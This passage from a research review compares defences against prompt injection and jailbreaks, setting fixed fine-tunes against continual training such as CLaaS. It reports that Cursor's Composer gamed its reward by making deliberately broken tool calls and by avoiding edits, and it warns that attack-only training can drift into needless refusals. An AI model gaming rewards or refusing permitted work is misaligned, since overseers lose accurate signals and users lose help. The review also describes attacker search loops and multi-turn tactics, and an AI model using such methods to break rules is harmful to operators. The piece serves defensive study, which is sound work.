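| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, the same model after fine-tuning | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
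| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Fine-tuning made Llama seven times as safe when measured by the fixed attack. Against the search attack, it made the model fail slightly less often and raised the median number of queries an attacker needed from 14 to 37. The attack therefore took more effort, which is what Vassilev wants from a defence, but few attackers would give up because they had to send 23 more messages.

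GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the model with specialised training, but it still failed in three out of four scenarios. With various filters and prompts added, the search attack succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test that.

### Do attackers learn, or only persist?

*Adaptive Adversaries* includes a direct test of whether attackers learn from feedback or just keep trying, which the CLaaS results left open. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests over 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password, and in another, it reviews scientific papers and must not let a forged instruction make it accept a particular submission.

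In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The ICML 2026 abstract for *Adaptive Adversaries* gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same first-round result. The success rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers set to save computing costs.

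To separate learning from persistence, the researchers ran 72 more contests on three of the scenarios. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only half could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attackers with this record won 13 of their 36 contests, and those without it won none. In these contests, nearly all the benefit of extra attempts came from learning. The sample is small, so attackers without a record could have a true success rate of almost 10% and still win none of 36 contests. The result also differs from the early experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where an attacker with a record of its failures did worse than would be expected from blind repetition. How well an attacker learns evidently depends on the attacker and the task.

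A fixed model remains vulnerable to an attack that has worked on it. The researchers took the messages from 62 contests the attacker had won and resent them three times to each of the three models. Against the model that had originally failed, the messages worked in 67.2% of trials. So if the student posts her story on a forum and the tutor's weights don't change, the story will probably work for her classmates too.

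Against the other two models, the same messages worked in only 11.8% of trials. A model can therefore score well on a test that replays old attacks merely by differing from the model those attacks came from. Messages that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but messages that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. These results don't show that an update makes most old attacks useless, because models from three different companies have much less in common than successive weekly versions of the same model.

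The averages hide large weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attackers beat Opus about 8% of the time on average, but in a follow-up with 60 contests per model and scenario, Opus leaked the password in 30 contests. It never fell for the forged instruction. Gemini leaked the password in only three contests but accepted the paper in 26. An operator who knew only the average for Opus would underestimate how often it loses when the attacker picks the right target.

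The success rate also depends on which model attacks. Opus beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of 105 contests, while GPT-5.4 beat a copy of itself in seven. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them found alone, although they used three times as many contests. A developer who trains a defence against one attacking model may therefore miss a large share of what other attackers would find.

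A model with fixed weights can still respond to persistence. In three other scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender saw each attempt as a new conversation, and 31.5% when it could see the earlier attempts. They won 14.8% when they also received instructions written for a continuing conversation. The tutor could become more careful after a third suspicious request from the same student, but it loses this advantage if she opens a new chat.

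These rates depend on what counts as a success. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports 108 successes in the 945 contests under its main scoring rules, which count particular outputs, such as the password or an acceptance of a paper. The total is 152 under a broader rule that also counts protected text a model quotes while refusing.

### Cisco's tests of fifteen models

A larger set of tests is harder to interpret. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results for 15 closed models that Cisco tested with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt from one turn to the next. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

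Some models that looked nearly immune to single prompts did much worse over several turns. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and that for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.19% to 11.16%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 18.10% to 73.35%. The three models in Amazon's Nova family moved the other way:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
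| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

This could not happen in *Adaptive Adversaries*, because a contest that an attacker wins in the first round still counts as a win after 15 rounds. Cisco's two rates come from separate sets of attacks. The single prompts use templates such as paraphrase and impersonation, while the multi-turn attacks use strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The Nova models may simply be weak against the templates. Likewise, the rise for GPT-5.4 could come partly from the different attack material, not only from the attacker's chance to adapt. Conley and Chang call their design comparative and do not claim that it identifies causes.

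Under the same attacks, the multi-turn attack success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. A fixed model's resistance can therefore vary widely with its settings, so a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies usually place around them. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users succeed. Because the tests did not compare training methods, they can't show whether a different kind of single fine-tune would have done better.

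### One training run with a live attacker

The best evidence that a model trained once can hold up against adapting attackers comes from IH-Challenge, the dataset that supplied the scenarios for CLaaS. Guo and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-5 Mini against an attacker that stayed active throughout training, producing a model they call GPT-5-Mini-R.

The researchers prepare a skeleton for each task in advance. It contains a rule from a trusted source, such as "never reveal this PIN", a blank for a message from a less trusted source, and a short program that checks whether a reply follows the rule. During training, an attacking language model without safety guardrails fills in the blank. It proposes a message, tests it on the current defender and revises it. After each test, it gets the program's verdict, some diagnostic information and sometimes the defender's reply.

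The final message becomes an example for reinforcement learning, with the checking program as the verifier. The researchers mixed in other tasks, such as tool use and writing, so the model would keep its general abilities.

To see why an attacker with frozen weights still produces harder attacks, treat it as a fixed procedure $S$ whose input is the current defender. At training step $t$ it produces the attack

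$$a_t = S(\theta_t).$$

$S$ stays the same while $\theta_t$ changes. A student whose ingenuity never changed would produce the same effect if she had ten tries at each new version of the tutor. A plain plea works on the first version, so she has no reason to look further. When the plea fails on a later version, she spends her remaining tries on something better. The defender then trains on her better attempt, which makes the next search even harder.

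In the notation of the minimax argument, $S$ stands in for the maximum over $\mathcal{A}$, the set of attacks open to the attacker. It is an imperfect substitute because it finds only single-message attacks that one attacking model can produce within its budget, on tasks that a short program can grade.

These are the main results, with the costs in the last four rows:

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
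|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate, average over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Defence success rate against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in GPT-5-Mini-R's system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on harmless IH-Challenge tasks that look forbidden | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Score on harmless tasks from TensorTrust, another dataset | 0.91 | 0.90 |
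| Win rate in ordinary chat against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The average over 16 benchmarks mainly measures transfer to attacks and tasks not in the training run. The maths tutor is one such task, and its success rate rose from 0.96 to 0.99 with the rule in a system message and from 0.97 to 0.99 with the rule in a developer message. The score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86 after training.

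Many of these benchmarks are fixed collections of attacks, and Meta SecAlign had also looked safe on that kind of test. GPT-5-Mini-R's score on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. This shows that the training carried over to a new setting, but it doesn't show how the new model would hold up against someone who used 800 queries to attack it. The fall in unsafe behaviour was measured on difficult conversations typical of real use, so it too is evidence of transfer and not of resistance to an adapting attacker.

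The trials with people come closer to testing attackers who adapt, because the 127 remote workers who attacked the models refined their messages as they went. Those who broke a given model on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. They made more attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, averaging 52 instead of 33, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When a second model checked the replies for violations, they succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

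The 11.7% appears to be the chance that one worker breaks one type of task, since there were 265 tasks but only 19 types. Usually 17 workers attacked each combination of model and type. If each worker had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed nearly nine times in ten. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier types. For an operator whose users share their discoveries, the chance that anyone succeeds is more relevant. Nasr and colleagues used this measure when they reported that people broke every scenario.

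Guo and colleagues also tested a situation close to the one in the CLaaS claim. They froze GPT-5-Mini-R and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily during training. It climbed much more slowly when a second model checked the defender's replies. The new attacker trained on the same dataset as the defender, so unfamiliar rules can't explain the failures. The attacker had found ways of attacking familiar rules that the original attacker had missed or that the defender had not fully learned to resist.

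After the training, the model's win rate in ordinary chat fell by five percentage points and its user preference score by six. OpenAI lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", while Guo and colleagues more accurately call them slight regressions. Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed. The perfect score on harmless IH-Challenge tasks is less impressive than it looks, because the training included exercises of the same type. The TensorTrust result is a better guide and suggests that needless refusals stayed about as common as before.

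### How far the two sets of results conflict

The results conflict less than they seem to. The failed training defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned mainly from attacks that their developers had prepared beforehand, while GPT-5-Mini-R learned from fresh attacks against it. Milad Nasr and colleagues had singled out this second kind of training as the one with a record of success in image classification. Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both studies.

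It is still uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the live attacker. Guo and colleagues did not train a second copy of GPT-5 Mini on the same tasks with attacks from a fixed list, so some of the improvement could come from the design of the tasks, the reliable grading or reinforcement learning itself. They criticise an earlier, similar dataset for its fixed and weaker attacks but did not compare the two in an experiment.

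Both studies include GPT-5 Mini. The search attack beat the original model in 75% of its scenarios, but neither study reports the same attack on GPT-5-Mini-R. The human trials can't substitute for that test because they used different tasks and far fewer attempts. A success rate of, say, 20% against the new model would make one round of training with a live attacker look like a strong defence, while 70% would suggest that the model had mostly learned to resist the attacker it trained with.

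Fallah and colleagues claim that a one-shot fine-tune "cannot solve" the problem. For training on a fixed list, that claim fits the experiments well, even if it is too strong in theory. When the training run includes a live attacker, whether one fine-tune is enough depends on how much failure an operator can accept. A school might be content with a tutor that most paid attackers fail to break after 50 attempts. The same failure rate would be alarming in an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send money, because a single successful attack could cause serious harm.

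In all these experiments, the attacker could learn while the defender's weights stayed fixed. The results show that attacks on a fixed defender succeed more often as the attacker adapts, but they can't show that updating the defender would prevent this. When the new attacker's success rate against GPT-5-Mini-R began to climb, an updating defender could have trained on the successful attacks, and the attacker would then have had to search for new ones. CLaaS lets a defender update in this way.

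## What happened when a model was trained on attacks as they arrived?

CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", began as code for personalising an assistant. As Fallah and colleagues described it in February 2026, a user comments on a reply and the system makes one small change to the model's weights. Their June paper applied the same idea to attacks. In its main experiment, the defence success rate against up to three attempts was 27.2% without updates and 75.2% with the best training method.

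That is a large gain for a small model. It is harder to say how much of it came from continual training. The answer depends on how the system learns and what Fallah and colleagues compared it with.

### From a conversation to new weights

An application reaches the model through an ordinary chat interface, so its developer doesn't have to handle the training. Behind the interface, CLaaS repeats five steps:

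1. The model answers a message with its current weights. In the experiment, the message comes from the attacker and the rules are in the system prompt.
2. A verifier scores the reply. Each scenario has a Python program that gives 1 if the reply kept every rule and 0 if it broke any. The system also turns the verdict into a few sentences of feedback.
3. The message, reply, score and feedback go into a replay buffer, a store of up to 512 past replies that the system can train on more than once.
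4. When the buffer holds at least 32 replies, a trainer on a separate processor draws a batch of 32 and adjusts the adapter.
5. The serving model loads the new adapter without restarting, and later replies come from the updated version.

The training is asynchronous, so neither processor waits for the other. The February code instead switched a single engine between answering users and training. A training step took 5 to 10 seconds and an attacked scenario took 30 to 60, so the trainer could finish several steps while one scenario ran. Training therefore added almost nothing to the waiting time.

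The buffer stores old replies because a deployed model gets only one chance at each conversation. In a laboratory, a developer can have the model answer the same prompt sixteen times and compare the results, but no one can see how a real student would have responded to a different hint. If the system used each reply for only one update, it would learn very little from a day's traffic. Reusing old replies, a method called experience replay, gets more training out of the same conversations. But by the time the trainer uses a reply, the model has changed since it wrote that reply.

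### Training on replies from an older version

Suppose version 10 of the tutor wrote a reply containing the word "factor" and gave that word a probability of 0.10. Version 14, now in training, would give it 0.15 in the same place. The importance ratio compares the two:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token, a word or part of a word, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Here the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two versions agree about this token.

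PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, puts the ratio into a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right].$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse things turned out than expected after that token. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. In CLaaS, $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If "factor" has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio reaches 1.2, so at 1.5 the old reply no longer raises the word's probability. For a token with a negative advantage, the old reply stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. If such a token has become more likely since the reply, the clip does not apply and training still lowers its probability.

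Clipping limits how far one old reply can move the model. It can't make the reply relevant if the current version would never write anything like it. CLaaS therefore also sets a maximum replay age. If version $v_i$ wrote reply $i$ and the current version is $v$, the trainer may use the reply only while

$$v-v_i\le A_{\max}.$$

The system deletes replies generated more than $A_{\max}$ updates ago. With $A_{\max}=1$, the model learns almost entirely from fresh replies, and with $A_{\max}=50$, it can learn from replies up to fifty updates old.

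REINFORCE++, another method in the experiment, corrects for differences between versions by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a reply and capping the product at 2, while PPO caps each token's ratio separately. Small differences compound when the ratios are multiplied over a long reply. In a reply of 200 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 for each token gives a product of about 7.3, far above the cap.

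Developers of other training systems face the same trade-off. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored replies because generating new ones takes a lot of computation. The system periodically shifts computing power between generation and training to keep the stored replies from getting too stale.

### How feedback becomes a corrected target

PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from the score alone. REINFORCE++ calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the batch's average score from the reply's score and dividing by the standard deviation. In a batch where 27% of replies followed the rules, every token of a successful reply would get an advantage of about 1.6, and every token of a failed one about −0.6. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from each point in the reply, and uses the difference between the actual score and the prediction as the advantage.

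Either way, the whole reply gets a single score of 0 or 1. If the tutor greets the student, explains factoring well and then gives away that x = −1, REINFORCE++ penalizes the greeting as much as the answer.

Self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO, gives each token its own correction. In the method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the same model is both student and teacher. The student writes a reply $y$ to a message $x$. The teacher is the model with the feedback $f$ added to its prompt. It goes back over the student's reply and, at each position, produces its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

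$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\ \|\ \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The "stopgrad" means that training moves the student towards the teacher, not the teacher towards the student.

In an example with invented figures, just before the tutor's reply gives in, the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to the token that starts the answer. The teacher, whose input states that the reply broke the rules, assigns it 0.05. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is about −2.5 here. If the student assigns 0.1 to a token that starts a hint and the teacher assigns it 0.5, that token's advantage is about +1.6, even though the student never generated it. The tokens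 of the greeting, on which student and teacher agree, have advantages near zero.

The corrected target is thus a set of probabilities along the student's own reply, so neither a person nor the teacher has to write a reference answer. But the teacher must judge better with the feedback than the student does without it. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that SDPO's guidance is only as good as this self-teacher, and proposes using that guidance for incorrect replies while training on correct ones through their scores. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's benefit grew with model size.

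Fallah and colleagues made the method more stable with two changes that Hübotter and colleagues had recommended. They replaced the KL divergence with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also made the teacher change slowly, setting each of its weights at every update to 99% of the old value plus 1% of the student's.

### The experiment and its scores

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. Fallah and colleagues randomly drew 100 scenarios from the 2,089 in IH-Challenge that combine several rules in one system prompt, and divided them into five splits of 20. The attacker could send up to three messages in each scenario and stopped at its first success. The researchers ran nine trials.

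Combining rules favours the attacker, who has to break only one of them while the defender has to keep them all. Fallah and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the main reason for updating the weights. They argue that notes on past attacks help little when the next scenario combines rules in a new way. This is a reason not to keep the lessons in the prompt, but it supports a single fine-tune as much as continual training.

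After each split, they saved the model and tested it on all five. This gives a table with five rows and five columns, where $R_{k,j}$ is the defence success rate on split $j$ of the version saved after split $k$. Let $K=5$ be the number of splits and $R_{0,j}$ the rate of the model without any updates. Three measures summarise such a table. In their usual form, final performance is the average of the last row,

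$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_{K,j}.$$

Forgetting compares the score on each split just after training on it with the score at the end:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(R_{j,j}-R_{K,j}\right).$$

A model that kept 70% of one split's scenarios safe at first and 60% at the end has forgotten ten percentage points' worth. Forward transfer uses the cells above the diagonal, which hold scores on splits that the model had not yet trained on:

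$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<j}\left(R_{k,j}-R_{0,j}\right).$$

Some researchers leave out the subtraction and report the plain average of these cells.

| Method | What the defender learns from | Final defence success rate, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | Nothing | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | Notes on past attacks, kept in the prompt | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | The score | 43.9% |
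| PPO | The score and a critic's predictions | 49.0% |
| SDPO | The score turned into written feedback | 75.2% |

All three kinds of weight update beat the unadapted model, SDPO by 48 percentage points. The notes didn't help. The rate with notes was 24.1%, slightly below the unadapted model's, but the unadapted model's rate has a margin of ±2.6 points, so the notes may have made no difference.

The attacker still succeeded within three attempts in about one scenario in four. This is far from a solution, given that Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers hundreds of queries.

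Part of the improvement may have come from shorter reasoning rather than better resistance to attacks. Qwen3-8B writes hidden reasoning before it answers, and if it reached the 8,192-token limit before finishing, the system counted a failed defence without checking any rule. In experiments by Hübotter and colleagues on science questions and tool use, SDPO produced replies up to eleven times shorter than a rival method's. Anyone repeating the CLaaS experiment should count these timeouts separately.

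### How old a reply can be

Replay made a large difference to both REINFORCE++ and SDPO:

| Maximum replay age | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | Collapsed | 75.2% |

With almost no replay, SDPO did about as well as REINFORCE++ at its best, and allowing older replies added another 30 points. REINFORCE++ gained nearly 13 points as the age limit on replies rose to 25, but its training collapsed at 50. The main results use an age limit of 50 for SDPO and 25 for the other two methods. With both at 25, SDPO's lead over REINFORCE++ is 24.5 points instead of 31.3.

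Fallah and colleagues attribute SDPO's tolerance for old replies to its slowly changing teacher, which they consider a better reference than the probabilities stored with each reply. The difference between the two methods' training targets probably matters too. When REINFORCE++ returns to an old failure, the score is still 0, so it can keep training the model against a mistake the model no longer makes. SDPO compares the current student with a nearly current teacher, so it stops correcting a reply once the two agree about it.

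An operator with little traffic would want a high replay age, but the safe limit depends on the method and perhaps on the task. Fallah and colleagues found that training was most sensitive to replay age and learning rate, and that too high a learning rate made the model collapse within one or two splits. They chose the final settings after trying configurations in two preliminary runs, apparently on the same 100 scenarios. A company defending a live model would have to choose its settings before seeing the attacks.

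### The model that stopped after twenty scenarios

The comparison left out a one-shot fine-tune, but the table of saved versions contains something close to one, a small fine-tune with a live attacker. The version saved after the first split had trained on 20 scenarios, and the researchers then tested it, without further training, on the other 80. Fallah and colleagues describe SDPO's scores as uniformly high across the whole table, which includes this version. If so, a model that stopped learning after 20 scenarios was already a strong defence on scenarios it had never seen.

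They present the even scores as a success for continual learning, since high scores above the diagonal mean forward transfer and steady scores below it mean little forgetting. But even scores also weaken the case for continuing to train. If a model began at 27% and then scored 75% in every cell of the table, forward transfer would be 48 points and forgetting would be zero, which is about as good as these measures get. Yet the version after the first split would be as good as the last, so the other four rounds of training would have achieved nothing. The real table surely has some variation, and later updates may have added several points, but only that added gain would support continuing to train.

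The feedback helps explain why so little training was so effective. After a failure, SDPO's teacher receives a message stating that the user's message was an attack and that "your system instructions take absolute priority over user requests". The wording is the same whether the attacker pleaded, posed as an administrator or told a story. Much of what SDPO trained into the weights may therefore be one general lesson about whose instructions come first, which a model needs to learn well but may need to learn only once.

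The fifth split also held the same kinds of rules as the first, because all 100 scenarios came from one random draw and the researchers shuffled them between runs. High forward transfer in these conditions is much like a good score on an ordinary held-out test. In a real deployment, the fifth month might bring new kinds of attacks, such as ones hidden in images or web pages.

Final performance is also limited as evidence because, by the end, the model had trained on every scenario in the test. The attacker wrote new messages, but the model had already seen the rules. The cells above the diagonal are a better guide to how the model would handle new customers with new rules.

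Fallah and colleagues also did not measure how often the model complied with benign requests. Every message in the experiment was an attack, and the feedback always labeled it as one, even when the model had resisted it. A model trained this way could learn to treat all users as attackers. For many rules, such as never revealing a codeword, a flat refusal scores as well as a helpful reply.

One more experiment could settle most of this. It would compare three copies of Qwen3-8B. The first would train on the first 20 scenarios and then be frozen. The second would train on all the scenarios before the test, with a live attacker and as many updates as the third copy gets, and then be frozen. The third would keep training during the test. Attackers would work on each copy directly, and harmless requests would be mixed in with the attacks. If the third copy came to resist more attacks than the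 second as the test went on, without refusing more harmless requests, that would be evidence for continual training.

### Was the attacker adapting?

That test would also need a stronger attacker. Fallah and colleagues support their claim by showing that the unadapted model's defence success rate falls as the attacker gets more attempts, but repeated attempts alone could have caused that fall. Five independent repeats of the first attempt would have lowered the rate to about 5%, well below the actual 16.1%.

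The first attempt succeeded about 46% of the time. In scenarios where it failed, the second and third attempts succeeded at an average rate of about 29% each, and the fourth and fifth at about 23%. The rate most likely dropped because the early attempts succeeded in the easy scenarios, which left the harder ones. Each extra attempt also gave the model another chance to run out of room for its reasoning.

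Researchers could run a second attacker that gets the same number of attempts but no feedback, as in *Adaptive Adversaries*, to measure how much of the first attacker's success comes from learning rather than from repeated attempts.

Whether the attacker kept any memory between scenarios matters even more, and the paper's protocol and worked example are inconsistent on this. The prompt for later attempts numbers them within a single scenario, which suggests the attacker had no lasting memory, but another passage describes an attacker that accumulates successful attack patterns.

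The attacker's instructions allow it to reuse an earlier attempt that worked, but the attack on each scenario ends at the first success, so there is never a successful attempt from the same scenario to reuse. Either the attacker carried successes over from other scenarios, or the instruction was left over from a different set-up. If nothing carried over, the experiment did not include attackers passing on tricks that worked, and their methods did not accumulate over time as the phrase "non-stationary distribution" suggests.

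### Later experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the CLaaS experiment. The closest follow-up, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. It gave Qwen3.5-9B, a slightly larger model from the same family, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code repository, operating one set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. The model attempted the tasks in sequence, and the researchers scored each attempt before the model could learn from it.

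Keeping past attempts in the prompt raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method. Also updating the weights with GRPO, which scores several attempts at one task against their average, raised it to 51.6%. Adding SDPO sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

This doesn't refute the CLaaS result, because the tasks had no attackers. An agent can write down how a database is organised and look it up next time, while a defender facing new rules and tricks has less to look up. Mirtaheri and colleagues also put more useful examples in the prompt. They kept whole attempts, including successful ones, whereas the notes in CLaaS left out the defender's replies and so showed many attacks but no good defence. A stronger version of in-context learning might have done better than 24.1%.

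GRPO would be hard to use on live conversations because it needs several attempts at each task. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 16 parallel attempts per round, which is possible with a simulated laboratory but not with a student waiting for an answer.

In *COPA*, published in August 2026, Sood, Gungor and Rosing used GRPO and replay to train Llama 3.1 8B against nine types of prompt injection, one type after another, with 30 updates for each. They then tested the finished model on attacks outside the training sequence, and the attack success rate stayed below 6% in all three test scenarios. In the hardest scenario, which used attacks built by automated optimisation, the rate was 74% for the undefended model and 25% for SecAlign, an earlier fine-tuned defence.

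COPA learns from a list of attack types fixed in advance, and no attacker reacts to its updates. Sood and colleagues also let the competing defences adapt at every stage, which makes the comparison between training methods fairer but means COPA's lead can't show the benefit of continual updates over a single round. The model had stopped learning before those tests, so its low rates are another example of a fixed model resisting attacks it had not trained on, although those attackers did not adapt to it.

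### Models that companies retrain within hours

Companies can retrain a live model quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done so since at least 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jain (2025) described its training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version, collect data on which suggestions people accepted and start the next round of training.

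Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

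In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the model for regressions before release. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

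Cursor takes the opposite approach to old replies. It has enough traffic to learn almost entirely from replies by the current version, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising. CLaaS relies on replay because it has so few conversations. A company that sees only a few dozen new attacks a week is in the same position as CLaaS, however many ordinary users it has.

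Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing the work. At first, the company left failed tool calls out of the training data, and the model began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked users questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward never favoured a return to editing, and the editing rate fell until the company changed the reward. A defence trained only on attacks could drift into needless refusals in the same way.

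Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a commercial model with a method very like SDPO. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools after it called one that didn't exist, and then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint as it did with the hint. Cursor used this to improve coding style and communication during training, before the model's release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a related system for learning from deployment, in which the model extracts general lessons from users' conversations and then trains them into its weights.

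None of these projects retrained a model to make it resist attacks. They show that continual training works at scale, but a defence can't simply copy their source of feedback. Cursor rewards the model when users are satisfied, which makes sense because most programmers want working code. But the student who talks the tutor into giving her the answer is also satisfied, so a tutor trained on her satisfaction would learn to give answers away.

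## Can developers find and train against new attacks before users meet them?

To find the tutor's weaknesses before students do, its developer can train a second model to play the student and attack the tutor in private. The developer can then train the tutor on the attacks that succeed and have the attacker try again on the improved version.

A private exercise avoids the problem with learning from users' satisfaction, because the developer knows which messages are attacks and no real user is harmed during training. But the tutor trains on attacks generated by a model, and students may invent different ones.

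If a developer stops this loop at release, the result is a single fine-tune. Training is continual if the developer keeps running the loop after release and ships the results.

### Two rounds against a trained attacker

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, built a loop of this kind for jailbreaks. The defender was Llama 3 8B trained with Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. The attacker was a 32-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek with little safety training.

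To give the attacker its first strategies, the researchers had GPT-4o read ten papers on jailbreaking and extract one from each. The attacker turned these strategies into messages aimed at forbidden goals. The strategy, message, reply and goal then went into a success buffer if the message worked and a failure buffer if it didn't.

For each goal, the attacker then read the record of its failed attempts, reasoned about why they had failed, and either revised the strategy or proposed a new one. It made eight attempts per goal on the first pass and one on each later pass, adding each failure to the record before the next attempt. An attack counted as a success only if two other models both judged the reply harmful. The search ended when the attacker had succeeded on 95% of the goals or had made five passes. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successful attacks halfway through the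 search and at the end.

Next came the defender's turn. Another model, told that each successful message was a jailbreak, wrote a short refusal to it. The defender trained on these pairs, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. The researchers also added XSTest, a collection that includes 250 harmless prompts which look dangerous, to discourage needless refusals. If $A_t$ is the attacker after $t$ rounds, $M_t$ the defender and $B_s$ the success buffer, the two updates are, in simplified form,

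$$A_{t+1}=F_1(A_t,M_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=F_2(M_0,B_s).$$

The attacker continues training from its previous version, but each new defender starts from the original model $M_0$ to guard against forgetting. The method is therefore periodic batch retraining, whereas CLaaS keeps adjusting the same adapter as conversations arrive.

For the test, the attacker had eight attempts at each of 100 new goals, and one success was enough:

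| Defender | Attack success rate before the attacker trains against this defender | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 73% |
| After one round | 4% | 9% |
| After two rounds | 7% | Not tested |

The attack success rate fell from 73% to 7%, but the 7% was measured with an attacker that had not yet trained against the final defender. Training against the current defender had raised the rate from 55% to 73% in the first round and from 4% to 9% in the second, so a third round would probably have raised it again.

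In a rough comparison from the table, the defender that stopped training after one round failed on 9 of 100 goals against the attacker's last version, and the defender that trained again failed on 7. That difference could easily be chance. Nearly all the measured benefit against this attacker came from the first round.

The second round mattered more against an attack that was not part of the training loop. Simple Adaptive Attack, an existing method that combines a template with a random search for extra text, succeeded in 100% of attempts against the original defender, 96% after one round and 38% after two. These figures depend on a strict automated rule for judging success. According to another judge, the original model had already resisted most of the attacks.

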